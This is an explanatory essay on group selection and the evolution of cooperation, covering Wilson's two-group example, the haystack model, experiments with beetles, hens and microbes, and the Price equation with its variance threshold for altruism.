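# Group selection, the evolution of cooperation, and competition between societies

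## Why cooperation is a puzzle for natural selection

Group selection is the idea that a trait that puts its bearer at a disadvantage can still spread because groups containing it do better than other groups. Biologists have used it to explain why animals help one another. Anthropologists and economists have applied it to human societies, whose customs and laws are passed on through learning rather than genes. Charles Darwin described the underlying problem in *The Descent of Man* (1871). The bravest men in a tribe would die in greater numbers than the rest and leave fewer children, so bravery ought to become rarer. Yet a tribe with many brave members would beat a tribe with few. Whether bravery spreads depends on the relative size of these two effects, and biologists took about a century to work out the arithmetic.

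### Why defectors win in a mixed population

An individual's fitness is the number of offspring it can expect to leave. For a custom or some other learned trait, the equivalent is the number of copies, meaning people who take the trait over. A cooperator pays a cost *c* in fitness so that another individual gains a benefit *b*. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Motives don't come into it: a bacterium that secretes an enzyme its neighbours can use is a cooperator. The interesting case is the one where *b* is larger than *c*, so that help does more good than it costs. When two individuals meet and each can help the other, the one named in the row receives:

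| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | *b* − *c* | −*c* |
| **Defector** | *b* | 0 |

A player gets *c* more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the partner does. But two cooperators each get *b* − *c*, which is more than the 0 that two defectors each get. Game theorists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma.

Now take a whole population of *N* individuals, *i* of them cooperators, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Biologists call such a population well mixed. The average payoffs are

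- cooperator: *b*(*i* − 1)/(*N* − 1) − *c*
- defector: *bi*/(*N* − 1)

A cooperator has only *i* − 1 possible helpers because it cannot help itself. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the defector's advantage, *c* + *b*/(*N* − 1), which is positive however many cooperators there are. Increasing the value of help, *b*, slightly widens the gap, because a cooperator's help goes to everybody except itself.

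The average payoff across the whole population is (*b* − *c*)*i*/*N*, which rises steadily with the number of cooperators. Average fitness is therefore highest when everyone cooperates and lowest when everyone defects, yet selection moves every mixed population towards universal defection. Selection lowers average fitness here, although people often assume it does the opposite, because how well each type does depends on how common the types are.

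The biologist David Sloan Wilson (1989) gives a numerical example in *Levels of Selection*. His altruists are cooperators in the sense above, because their behaviour lowers their own fitness relative to other members of the group and raises that of the group. In a group of 100, half are altruists, and each individual would leave 10 offspring if nobody helped anybody. If *b* is 5 and *c* is 1, the average altruist leaves 11.47 offspring and the average selfish individual 12.53. Offspring are the same type as their parent, so the altruists' share falls from 50% to 47.8% in one generation and keeps falling until none are left. Everyone then leaves 10 offspring, whereas members of a group of pure altruists would leave 14 each.

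Cooperation can evolve only if some mechanism directs its benefits towards cooperators. The mathematical biologist Martin Nowak counts five such mechanisms, including group selection.

### Two groups instead of one

Wilson kept the same payoffs but divided the population into two groups of 100, one with 20 altruists and one with 80. Altruists help only members of their own group. Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober reused the example in their book *Unto Others* (1998), and it has become the standard illustration of how group selection works.

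| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per altruist | 9.96 | 12.99 | 12.38 |
| Offspring per selfish member | 11.01 | 14.04 | 11.62 |
| Total offspring | 1,080 | 1,320 | 2,400 |
| Altruists' share of offspring | 18.4% | 78.7% | 51.6% |

The altruists' share falls within each group, from 20% to 18.4% in group 1 and from 80% to 78.7% in group 2, but it rises from 50% to 51.6% across the two groups combined. This happens because group 2 produced 240 more offspring than group 1, and most of group 2's offspring are altruists. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox: a trend that appears within every part of the data reverses in the total.

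It helps to look at who lives with whom. For the average altruist in this population, about 68% of the other members of its group are altruists. For the average selfish individual the figure is about 32%. That difference of some 35 percentage points, multiplied by a benefit of 5, is worth about 1.8 offspring to the altruist, and being an altruist costs only 1. Biologists call this tendency of cooperators to meet other cooperators more often than chance would have it assortment. Had both groups started with 50 altruists there would have been no assortment, and the result would have been the same fall to 47.8% as in the undivided population. (The Price equation, which a later section sets out, splits the change into its within-group and between-group parts exactly.)

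### Why the groups have to mix

The 51.6% comes from adding the two groups' offspring together, and Wilson points out in a footnote that this step needs a biological justification. The offspring have to mix physically or compete to colonise new places. If they do neither, and each group stays on its own patch that feeds only 100, group 2's extra offspring die for lack of room and both groups return to 100 members. The altruists' overall share then falls to the average of 18.4% and 78.7%, or about 48.6%.

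Unlimited room to grow only delays the altruists' decline. If the two groups never mix and never stop growing, Wilson's formulas show the altruists' overall share rising for eight generations, to about 59%, and then falling permanently. By then most of the population is in group 2, where altruists have been a shrinking share from the start. Powers, Heys and Watson (2012), in *How to Measure Group Selection in Real-world Populations*, state the general result that, without a stage at which groups mix, selfish behaviour eventually takes over every group that had even one selfish founder. Richard Dawkins named this weakness "subversion from within" in 1976, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*.

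A temporary rise of this kind also happens in real organisms. *Interactions mediated by a public good transiently increase cooperativity* (Becker, Wienand and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments with the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas putida*. Some of its cells release pyoverdine, a molecule that captures iron, which any nearby cell can then use. Producers grew 3 to 10% more slowly than a strain that made no pyoverdine, but when iron was very scarce the non-producers could not grow at all without it. The researchers started many separate populations with different proportions of the two strains and pooled samples from them as they grew. The producers' overall share rose at first because the populations with more producers started growing sooner. It later fell, in this case because extra pyoverdine did nothing for growth above a concentration of roughly one micromole per litre. The populations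 rich in producers then lost their advantage, while making the molecule still slowed the producers' growth.

Mixing therefore has to happen before the early advantage of the cooperative groups runs out, and then it has to happen again and again. Mixing alone isn't enough, though, because the new groups must also differ from one another. Pool the 2,400 offspring of Wilson's example and deal them out at random into a great many groups, and an altruist's neighbours are no more likely to be altruists than anyone else's. The assortment is gone. Fontanari and Santos (2024), in *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model of temporarily formed random groups*, derive what follows for a model that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in the 1970s. If a fraction *q* of the pool are altruists, and everyone has a fitness of 1 before any help changes hands, the fraction in the next generation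 is

*q*′ = *q*(1 − *c* + *bq*) / (1 + (*b* − *c*)*q*)

Algebra shows that *q*′ is smaller than *q* whenever *q* is less than 1, regardless of the size of the benefit or the groups. With Wilson's numbers, where the starting fitness is 10, one round of random regrouping reduces the altruists' share from 51.6% to about 49.5%, which wipes out their earlier gain.

This conclusion applies to strong altruism, where the giver gets none of the benefit it provides. In weak altruism, all *n* members of the group, including the giver, share the benefit equally. If the giver's share, *b*/*n*, is greater than *c*, altruists spread even in randomly formed groups, although selfish members of the same group still do better. Weak altruism is therefore much less of a puzzle.

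The usual explanation for how strong altruism evolves is that groups form non-randomly, as when relatives, who tend to carry the same genes, live together. But Fletcher and Zwick (2004), in *Strong altruism can evolve in randomly formed groups*, showed that it can also evolve in random groups that last for more than one generation before they mix. Altruists lose in the first generation. By the second, each group consists of the offspring of a few founders, so the small initial differences between groups have grown and altruists live disproportionately among altruists. The gains of that generation can more than make up for the earlier loss.

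The microbial models covered in the review *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019) fit this pattern. In these models, small founding populations grow, merge, and split up again. Cooperators lose ground within every mixed population, but repeated regrouping can keep them at a stable share of the whole. Regrouping must come early, while the more cooperative populations are still larger, unless some populations started with only cooperators.

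Fontanari and Santos found a more unusual exception. In their model, random groups that last a single generation can favour strong altruism if each offspring needs two different parents from the same group. In a group of two, both members must be parents of every offspring. A selfish member therefore cannot outbreed its partner, and selection acts only on differences in output between groups. The effect is weaker in larger groups, where initially rare altruism takes over only if its cost is small and its benefit large. Few biologists would use this model to explain animal cooperation, but it shows that the impossibility result depends on assumptions about reproduction that modellers usually make without comment.

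### Two meanings of "group selection"

The phrase covers two different processes, and a good deal of the quarrelling over it comes from people who have different ones in mind.

In one process, which specialists call "multilevel selection 1", selection changes how common a trait is among individuals. Groups matter because they are the surroundings in which individuals succeed or fail, and a group counts as fit if its members leave many offspring, who then scatter. Wilson's two groups are an example. In the other process, "multilevel selection 2", selection changes how many groups there are of each kind. Groups multiply by splitting in two or sending out colonists who found similar groups, while other groups die out.

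In *The Evolution of Altruism*, the philosopher Peter Gildenhuys (2003) argues that Sober and Wilson's comparison of groups with Darwin's organisms breaks down because organisms leave offspring like themselves, while these groups dissolve at the end of every cycle and leave no daughter groups. He adds that the calculation of how many offspring each individual leaves uses no figure for "group fitness". In his account, the altruists do better than the selfish individuals because they receive most of the altruism. Across both groups, altruism brings the altruists a net 238 extra offspring and the selfish individuals 162, and no separate force of group selection is needed to explain the result.

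Wilson answered this kind of objection in 1989. He accepted that averaging the fitness of altruists over all groups gives 12.38, which is more than 11.62, but argued that calling this "individual selection" makes the term mean "whatever evolves", so that it no longer rules anything out. Powers and colleagues take a middle position. They hold that the result must be explicable through the fitness of individuals, and also that the more cooperative groups contributed more to the next generation. Everyone in this dispute accepts the numbers in the table, but they disagree about which description of them gives the cause. The same disagreement recurs in the argument over whether group selection and kin selection are the same thing.

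Group selection is harder to explain away when groups found new groups. Wilson's example is the myxoma virus, which Australia introduced to control its rabbits. The viruses in one rabbit form a group. A strain that multiplies fast outcompetes slower strains inside that rabbit, but it also kills the rabbit sooner. The mosquitoes that carry the virus bite only living rabbits, so the viruses in a rabbit die with it. Groups of milder strains therefore live longer and start more infections. Within a few years rabbits were dying at a lower rate, partly because they had evolved resistance and partly because the virus had become less lethal.

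Human societies also form, split, absorb one another and disappear, and their rules differ far more than the genes of neighbouring animal groups usually do. Some of those rules affect the arithmetic above. A society that pools part of what each member gains and divides the pool equally, as a flat tax with equal payments would, narrows the gap between its defectors and its cooperators. Has competition between societies favoured such rules? And if one society grows faster than its neighbours, for this or any other reason, will it displace them, or will they first copy what it does or draw away its people and wealth?

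## Why biologists rejected early group selection, and what later experiments found

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin argued that competition between tribes had made people more moral. A winning tribe would often grow further by absorbing the losers. In time another tribe with even more courage, sympathy and loyalty would overcome it, so these qualities would slowly spread through the world.

Since the brave tend to die young, Darwin also had to explain how any tribe came to have many of them, and he looked for forces within the tribe that could make people braver. He suggested that people learn that those who help others usually get help in return, and that they love praise and dread blame. A man who died for glory might do his tribe more good by his example than by leaving children who took after him. Much of this explanation relies on imitation rather than inheritance. Darwin had little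 evidence for the contest between tribes beyond relics of vanished peoples and the colonial expansion of his own century. He admitted that it was very hard to say why one tribe had succeeded and another hadn't.

### Animals that hold back

Later writers applied the idea to birth rates. *Evolution of Social Behavior* (Bergstrom 2002), an economist's review of the debate, traces this to the sociologist Alexander Carr-Saunders, who argued in 1922 that abortion, infanticide and long abstinence kept small-scale societies near the population size that gave each person the most food. He argued that only group selection could explain this.

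The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards extended the claim to much of the animal kingdom in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962). In his view, animals compete for territory or rank instead of competing directly for food, and this keeps their numbers at a level the food supply can sustain. He noted that many animals live in more or less isolated populations and eat food that stays in one place. A population that overeats therefore ruins its own supply and dies out, leaving the populations that hold back. He argued that restraint spreads this way, even though an animal that bred as fast as it could would leave more offspring than its neighbours.

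Wynne-Edwards knew about that weakness, according to Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 4*, part of a series of essays defending group selection. He thought selection between groups would easily outweigh it, but had no calculation to show this. Greene, McPeek and colleagues (2025) note in *Multilevel Selection in the Margins* that the best-known supposed case of animals limiting their own numbers, lemmings throwing themselves off cliffs, is a myth.

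### Williams's objections

George C. Williams, an American evolutionary biologist, answered in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A trait can benefit a group without having evolved for that reason. A herd of fast deer loses fewer members to wolves than a herd of slow deer, but selection among single deer is enough to make each of them fast. The safety of the herd is a by-product.
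2. Biologists should therefore call something an adaptation only when it shows signs of design for the purpose in question. Williams called adaptation "a special and onerous concept".
3. If selection among individuals and selection among groups would both explain a trait, biologists should prefer the simpler explanation, which is selection among individuals.
4. Selection can build an adaptation only if it is strong enough to outpace chance and mutation. Williams thought that only competition between alleles, the alternative versions of a gene, met this condition.

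Biologists rejected Wynne-Edwards's argument mainly because his cases had simpler explanations. A bird that lays fewer eggs in a crowded year may raise more chicks over its lifetime than one that lays as many as it can. An animal that defends more land than it needs in a normal year may need all of it in a bad one. In both cases the behavior benefits the animal itself or its close relatives.

This is a good reason not to infer group selection whenever a group does well. But parsimony only helps us choose between explanations that both fit the evidence, so it can't show that selection between groups is weak. Biologists needed a model to show that.

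### The haystack model

In an interview for Web of Stories, the British biologist John Maynard Smith recalled a long talk in Oxford with the zoologists David Lack, Niko Tinbergen and Arthur Cain, in which all four agreed that Wynne-Edwards's idea was interesting but false. They wanted to distinguish it from W. D. Hamilton's idea that altruism can spread when it helps relatives who carry the same genes, so that evening they coined the term "kin selection" for Hamilton's idea. Maynard Smith's *Group Selection and Kin Selection* (1964), a three-page paper, contained the first formal model of group selection.

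It describes a species of mouse that lives only in haystacks:

1. One fertilised female settles each haystack. She brings four genes for temperament, two of her own and two from her mate, and each gene is either docile or aggressive.
2. Her descendants breed inside the haystack for several generations. If even one of the four genes was aggressive, the aggressive gene has completely replaced the docile one by harvest time.
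3. A haystack that started with four docile genes stays docile, and it produces more mice than the others.
4. At harvest all the mice leave, mix across the whole meadow and found next year's haystacks.

Bergstrom works through an equivalent version in which two mice found each haystack and reproduce without mating. A haystack with at least one aggressive founder produces *r* mice. A haystack with two timid founders produces *r*(1 + *K*), so *K* measures how much the group gains from peace. Each founder, named in the row, leaves this many descendants:

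| | Other founder timid | Other founder aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Timid** | *r*(1 + *K*)/2 | 0 |
| **Aggressive** | *r* | *r*/2 |

If a fraction *x* of all mice are timid and founders pair up at random, the averages are

- timid: *xr*(1 + *K*)/2
- aggressive: *xr* + (1 − *x*)*r*/2 = *r*(1 + *x*)/2

Timid mice spread only if *xK* is greater than 1, where *x* is the fraction of mice that are timid and peaceful haystacks produce 1 + *K* times as many mice as the others. If peaceful haystacks produce less than twice as many mice (*K* below 1), timid mice can never spread. If they produce three times as many (*K* = 2), timid mice spread once they are more than half of the population. But if only 1% of mice are timid, *K* has to be over 100. A few timid mice in an aggressive population therefore have practically no chance, and Maynard Smith concluded that aggression almost always wins.

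The model assumes that the timid gene vanishes from every mixed haystack. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 9* points out that this gives the gene the largest possible disadvantage within groups. The criticism is fair, and relaxing the assumption changes the result. Suppose that in Bergstrom's version a timid founder's descendants still make up 40% of a mixed haystack at harvest. With *K* = 2, timid mice now spread once they pass 10% of the population, instead of 50%. They still can't spread from a handful of mutants, because a rare timid mouse nearly always shares its haystack with an aggressive one and leaves fewer descendants than its partner.

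Altruists always decline as a share of the population in Hamilton's model of randomly formed groups. Bergstrom proves that the same holds in any haystack model where the founders' numbers of descendants follow a prisoner's dilemma, a result he calls the "Iron Rule of Selfishness". This happens because random grouping gives cooperators and defectors the same mixture of neighbours on average, and a defector does better than a cooperator with any given set of neighbours.

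### Migration, slow turnover and the single defector

The mice in the haystack model stay in their own haystack until harvest. In nature, animals move between groups, which reduces the differences that selection between groups depends on. If a group made up entirely of cooperators and one made up entirely of defectors swap 5% of their members every generation, the gap between their shares of cooperators shrinks from 100 percentage points to 35 after ten generations and 12 after twenty, even without selection. The total number of cooperators stays the same.

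Groups also tend to last much longer than their members. Selection among individuals can act in every generation, but selection among groups can act only when groups die, split or send out colonists. A University of Utah lecture gives these as the two main reasons for thinking group selection is weak, and adds that detailed mathematical models support the same conclusion.

A single defector can destroy cooperation in a group. Suppose one defector joins 99 cooperators, and defectors leave 5% more offspring than cooperators in each generation. If the first defector's descendants survive the first few generations, when chance could easily eliminate them, defectors will make up about 57% of the group after 100 generations and more than 99% after 200. Selection between groups can counter this only if groups with defectors die out and groups without them take their place well before then.

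Several modellers in the 1970s dropped the artificial harvest and let groups die at different times and exchange migrants. Bergstrom reports that cooperators could survive in these models for some parameter values. Survival was easier when few individuals founded each group, few migrated, and selfish groups died out much more often than cooperative ones. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists similar conditions and says they seem so rare that most biologists consider this kind of group selection an improbable explanation of cooperation.

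### What the objections leave open

According to Greene and colleagues, biologists in the 1960s and 1970s generally considered group selection "theoretically possible" but highly improbable in the real world. Bergstrom's theorem specifies the exceptions in a haystack model, where cooperation can survive if groups form non-randomly, as families do, or if the founders aren't really playing a prisoner's dilemma.

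The second exception is broader than it sounds. Dan Cohen and Ilan Eshel showed in 1976 that if groups last long enough, a population of cooperators can resist defectors even when defectors always reproduce faster than the cooperators in their own group. A defector who founds a group with cooperators does well at first, but its descendants end up in a group full of other defectors, which grows more slowly than all-cooperator groups. Over the group's lifetime, the defector's line grows less than a cooperator's line elsewhere. But a population of defectors is also stable, so the model better explains how cooperation could last than how it could start.

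These qualifications mostly failed to reach students. Greene and colleagues examined nine widely used textbooks on evolution and animal behaviour. All nine mentioned group selection, but only three used the term "multilevel selection", and six defined natural selection as something that acts on individuals. Where the books discussed the controversy, they most often said that individual selection was the better explanation. Greene and colleagues study multilevel selection and want it taught more, but readers can easily check these counts.

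### Breeding whole groups

The arguments above are about how often group selection should matter. An experimenter can choose which groups reproduce, and so test whether group selection can change a population at all.

Michael Wade tested group selection on flour beetles (*Tribolium castaneum*) in the 1970s. He formed groups at random, let them breed, and founded each new round from the largest groups in one line and the smallest groups in another. After nine rounds, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, groups in the high line averaged 178 beetles and groups in the low line 20. Selection within the groups may well have worked against the high line, because flour beetles eat one another's eggs and pupae, which feeds the eater and shrinks the group. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, a review of livestock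 breeding, adds that individual selection had no effect on group size. Charles Goodnight ran a similar experiment on the small plant *Arabidopsis*, in which leaf area responded to selection of groups but not of single plants.

Selecting groups can work where selecting individuals fails, partly because an animal's genes affect its neighbours as well as itself. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* explains that breeders separate a gene's "direct" effect on its carrier from its "associative" effect on the animals around it. Suppose a gene makes a hen lay ten more eggs by bullying her way to the feed, but makes each of her eight cage-mates lay two fewer. A breeder who picks the best individual layers will pick bullies, even though each one lowers her cage's total by six eggs. Selecting whole cages by their total output instead will get rid of the gene.

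William Muir's experiment with laying hens, published in 1996, shows how large the effect can be. He put hens with the same father together in cages of nine and kept or rejected each family based on how the whole cage performed. In the second generation, 68% of the hens died. By the sixth, 8.8% died, about the same as for unselected hens that lived alone, where no other hen could hurt them.

These results surprised people who had trusted the models. According to the Utah lecture, the beetles responded more strongly than theory predicted because the theory implicitly assumed that genes act independently of one another. Goodnight later reviewed the field and found that group selection had worked in every laboratory experiment, according to Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 14*.

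These experiments are weak evidence of how common group selection is in the wild, because the experimenters supplied the conditions that critics think are rare. Wade and Muir decided which groups would reproduce, how often, and by what measure. They kept migrants out and discarded failing groups completely, so no survivors could carry their genes into the successful ones. Muir also judged each cage as a unit, so a hen gained nothing in the selection by beating her cage-mates, and his cages held half-sisters, who resemble one another more than unrelated hens do. The experiments do show that groups can differ in ways their descendant groups inherit, and that these differences can be large. But Williams and Maynard Smith's objection was about natural populations, where no experimenter selects the groups.

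### Letting groups of microbes compete

Microbes allow a less artificial test. The experimenter can divide a population into groups, let them grow, and pool them all, so that each group contributes in proportion to its growth and the experimenter doesn't choose among them.

In 2009, Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler engineered bacteria to be cooperators or defectors. The cooperators released a costly signal that switched on antibiotic resistance in any cell that received it. Their share fell in every mixed group but rose in the population as a whole, as in Wilson's two-group example. This overall rise could last only for a limited time because, as De Vargas Roditi, Boyle and Xavier (2013) explain in *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait*, resistance made the groups grow faster without raising the number of cells they could finally support. In their simulations of this kind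 of cooperation, cooperators lost once the slower groups had time to catch up, however unevenly the two strains were spread among the groups.

Their own experiment used a lasting benefit. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* can swarm across a soft surface if its cells secrete a lubricant. A colony of secreting cells reached the edge of a nine-centimetre dish within 24 hours, while a colony that made no lubricant stayed less than a centimetre wide. Despite this large advantage to the group, the secreting cells' share fell whenever the researchers mixed the two strains in one colony. Once about half the founding cells were secreting cells, adding more did little for the colony.

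They then calculated how separate the strains would have to be, on a scale from 0 (every colony has the same mixture) to 1 (no colony is mixed). Starting from equal numbers, cooperators gained only above 0.53. To take over completely they needed more than 0.84, which random scattering would produce only if colonies started from an average of 0.65 cells, so that many potential sites got none. Wild *P. aeruginosa* solves the problem more easily by waiting to make the lubricant until it has carbon to spare, so that helping does little to slow its growth.

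Wen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation*, tested the most extreme kind of altruism by engineering *E. coli* cells that burst when they meet an antibiotic and release an enzyme that destroys it. In a group of only these cells, a few survive and regrow. In a mixed group, the defectors recover first and take over. A group of only defectors barely grows. A robot spread the cells at random over plates with 384 small wells. After the cells multiplied, it added the antibiotic and pooled the survivors.

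If half the cells are cooperators and wells start with an average of 2 ln 2, or about 1.4, cells, chance leaves a quarter of the wells empty, a quarter with only cooperators, a quarter with only defectors, and a quarter with both. If mixed wells and all-cooperator wells end up with equally many cells, the all-cooperator wells yield as many cooperators as the mixed wells yield defectors, so the proportions don't change. With fewer founders per well, cooperators gain. In the experiment, the break-even point was about 1.5 cells. A stronger dose of antibiotic let cooperators gain even at an average of two, because the defectors in mixed wells grew less. So total self-sacrifice can persist through competition between groups if most groups start from one or two cells, as some bacterial colonies may.

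Defectors are a threat in all of these experiments, but *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* (Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes a situation in which cooperators need them. The result comes from a mathematical model, supported by a simulated film of bacteria, and nobody has yet tested it on living cells. In the model, groups grow and split in two when they are full, and defectors multiply faster than cooperators. At each step there is a fixed chance that one group dies, and groups with more cooperators are less likely to be the one.

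Because only one group can die at a time, each group's risk falls as the number of groups grows. If the chance of a death is 70% per step, the average group runs a 3.5% risk when there are 20 groups and a 1% risk when there are 70. Groups of cooperators may split too slowly to survive the dangerous early period on their own. Groups of defectors split quickly, which increases the number of groups and lowers the risk for all of them. Once the environment is full, the cooperative groups replace the defectors because they die less often.

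The result depends on deaths rising more slowly than the number of groups, as might happen if predators can reach only the edge of a colony. When each group's survival was independent of the others, defectors did not affect whether cooperators survived. When the environment had room for only a few groups, cooperators could drive out the defectors and then go extinct, because too few groups remained to withstand the losses.

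## Selection within groups and between groups: the Price equation

In Wilson's two groups and in most of the microbial experiments, cooperators lost ground inside every mixed group but gained in the population as a whole. The Price equation quantifies both the loss and the gain. George Price, an American, had been a chemist on the Manhattan Project, a science journalist and an IBM employee before he took up evolutionary theory in London. He published the equation in 1970 and extended it to groups in 1972, and Hamilton developed the group version in 1975. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank 2012) traces essentially all modern discussion of group selection back to this work.

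### Deriving the equation

Suppose group *j* holds a fraction *q*ⱼ of the population. Altruists make up a fraction *P*ⱼ of its members, and its members leave an average of *W*ⱼ offspring each. Across the whole population, the altruists' share is *p* and the average number of offspring is *w̄*.

1. Group *j*'s offspring make up *q*ⱼ*W*ⱼ/*w̄* of the next generation. Altruists make up *P*ⱼ + Δ*P*ⱼ of those offspring, where Δ*P*ⱼ is the change in their share inside the group.
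2. Adding up the groups gives the altruists' new overall share: *p*′ = Σ *q*ⱼ(*W*ⱼ/*w̄*)(*P*ⱼ + Δ*P*ⱼ).
3. Subtracting the old share, *p* = Σ *q*ⱼ*P*ⱼ, and multiplying by *w̄* gives *w̄*Δ*p* = Σ *q*ⱼ(*W*ⱼ − *w̄*)*P*ⱼ + Σ *q*ⱼ*W*ⱼΔ*P*ⱼ.

Statisticians write this as

*w̄*Δ*p* = Cov(*W*ⱼ, *P*ⱼ) + E(*W*ⱼΔ*P*ⱼ)

Cov is the covariance between groups, which is positive when groups with more altruists leave more offspring per member. E is the average over the groups of the change inside each one. If offspring always have the same trait as their parents, *W*ⱼΔ*P*ⱼ is the covariance between being an altruist and leaving offspring within group *j*. The equation can therefore be applied again to split selection inside a group into selection between and within its subgroups, and likewise at each lower level.

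Here are the numbers for Wilson's example:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists' share, *P*ⱼ | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Offspring per member, *W*ⱼ | 10.8 | 13.2 | 12 |
| Change in share, Δ*P*ⱼ | −0.0156 | −0.0127 | |
| *W*ⱼΔ*P*ⱼ | −0.168 | −0.168 | −0.168 |

Each group's share of altruists differs from the average by 0.3, and its number of offspring differs from the average by 1.2, so the covariance is 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36. Dividing by 12 gives a between-group gain of 0.030. The within-group loss is 0.168/12 = 0.014. The net change is +0.016, which raises the altruists' share from 50% to 51.6%.

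If each group's patch can feed only 100 individuals, the two groups contribute equally to the next generation, so the covariance is zero and only the within-group loss is left.

### How different the groups have to be

The variance of a yes-or-no trait within a group is *P*ⱼ(1 − *P*ⱼ), which is 0.16 in both of Wilson's groups. The variance between the groups is 0.3², or 0.09. The total is 0.25, so the between-group share is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. Population geneticists call this share F_ST, a measure introduced by Sewall Wright. It is 0 when all groups have the same composition and 1 when each group contains only one type.

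F_ST is also a measure of assortment, as Bowles, Choi and Hopfensitz (2002), in *The Co-evolution of Individual Behaviors and Social Institutions*, explain. It equals the gap in the share of altruists between the average altruist's group and the average selfish individual's group. (For Wilson's example the gap was about 0.35 earlier, not 0.36, because that count left out the individual itself.)

To find how large F_ST must be, let *L* be the number of offspring an altruist loses compared with selfish members of its own group, and let *G* be the number of extra offspring per member in a group of pure altruists compared with a group that has none. In Wilson's example *L* is *c* + *b*/(*n* − 1), or 1.05, and *G* is *b* − *c*, or 4. The between-group part of the Price equation is then *G* times the between-group variance, and the within-group part is −*L* times the average within-group variance.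 Altruism spreads if

between-group variance / within-group variance = F_ST/(1 − F_ST) > *L*/*G*

Altruism spreads if the ratio of between-group to within-group variance exceeds the ratio of the individual's cost to the group's benefit. With Wilson's numbers, these ratios are 0.56 and 0.26, so the altruists' share grows. It would still grow slightly if the groups started with 27 and 73 altruists, but not with 28 and 72. The threshold value of F_ST is about 0.21. In very large groups, the condition simplifies to F_ST > *c*/*b*.

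*G* depends on how groups compete as well as on how much altruists help. In *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism* (2006), the economist Samuel Bowles assumes that groups already occupy all the land, so an altruistic group can grow only by taking territory from another. Altruists then contribute to *G* only by helping their group win.

### What raises and lowers F_ST

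Small groups differ more by chance. If groups of *n* form at random, F_ST is 1/*n* on average: 0.01 for groups of 100 and 0.25 for groups of four. But this can't rescue strong altruism by itself, because the break-even value is also higher in small groups. With Wilson's kind of payoffs it is

1/*n* + (*c*/*b*)(*n* − 1)/*n*

Chance supplies exactly the 1/*n* and none of the rest. This is why altruists always decline in Hamilton's randomly formed groups.

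Small numbers help altruists much more when a few founders' descendants fill a large group. Suppose each group of 100 descends from four randomly chosen founders with 25 descendants each. F_ST is then about 0.25, above the break-even value of 0.21 for groups of 100. This calculation leaves out any decline in the altruists' share while the group is growing. Bowles suggests that the unstable climate of the late Pleistocene caused repeated population crashes and recolonisation by small bands, which would have raised F_ST among early humans.

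Groups can also be more alike than they would be by chance. Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, consider a population where every group has exactly one cooperator, so F_ST is 0. Cooperators then do worse than defectors, even if a cooperator's own share of the benefit it produces exceeds the cost of cooperating, because every defector has a cooperator in its group and no cooperator shares its group with another cooperator.

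Migration lowers F_ST. In the earlier example of a group of cooperators and a group of defectors that swap 5% of their members every generation, F_ST starts at 1 and falls by 19% a generation. After eight generations it is below 0.19, too low for altruism to spread with Wilson's payoffs. But chance keeps creating new differences between small groups. In Wright's model of genes that selection doesn't affect, the two effects balance when F_ST is roughly 1/(1 + 4*M*), where *M* is the number of migrants each group receives per generation. F_ST is then about 0.2 with one migrant and 0.02 with ten.

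F_ST can rise again when groups split. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane suggested in 1932 that when successful tribes grow too large and split, a few of the new tribes will have a very high share of altruists. Hamilton added that the effect is stronger if people choose whom to leave with, as friends and relatives do. If a group of 100 with 50 altruists splits in half at random, F_ST between the halves averages about 0.01. If 40 altruists and 10 non-altruists leave together, it is 0.36.

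Bowles notes that foragers also shun or expel people who break the rules, which keeps selfish people out of cooperative groups. A selfish person can avoid this only by behaving like an altruist and accepting the same disadvantage. But expelling somebody also puts those who do it at a disadvantage while benefiting the whole group, so it is itself altruistic. Bowles thinks a moderate amount of expulsion is plausible.

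Selection can also change F_ST. If altruists disappear everywhere, no differences remain for selection between groups to act on. In Bowles's simulations the differences took a long time to disappear, and F_ST first rose for tens of generations, even under strong selection against altruists. He argues that groups split and died out often enough to renew the differences before they vanished. His estimates of F_ST among foragers are discussed later, along with the much larger differences between groups in learned customs.

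### An identity, not a prediction

The derivation's only biological assumption is that offspring have parents, so the equation holds for any population. Its critics consider it empty for this reason. The economist Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's remark that you win by scoring one more goal than the opponent. (Van Veelen later proposed a generalised version, which matters for the dispute over kin selection.) In *Price's equation made clear* (2020), the evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner replies that the remark is useful to a child who doesn't yet know the aim of football. He thinks the equation defines selection and does not predict its results.

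Gardner is right that a definition can be useful, but this one leaves a lot undetermined. In Wilson's example, the equation accounts exactly for the altruists' rise to 51.6%. It also accounts exactly for the next step, whether the offspring mix at random and the altruists fall back to 49.5% or the groups stay apart and the altruists' share keeps rising for several more generations. It can't be used to predict which will happen, because it contains nothing about how new groups form. Frank accepts this and adds that any model with equally few assumptions has the same limitation. Price intended the equation mainly for theory rather than numerical calculation.

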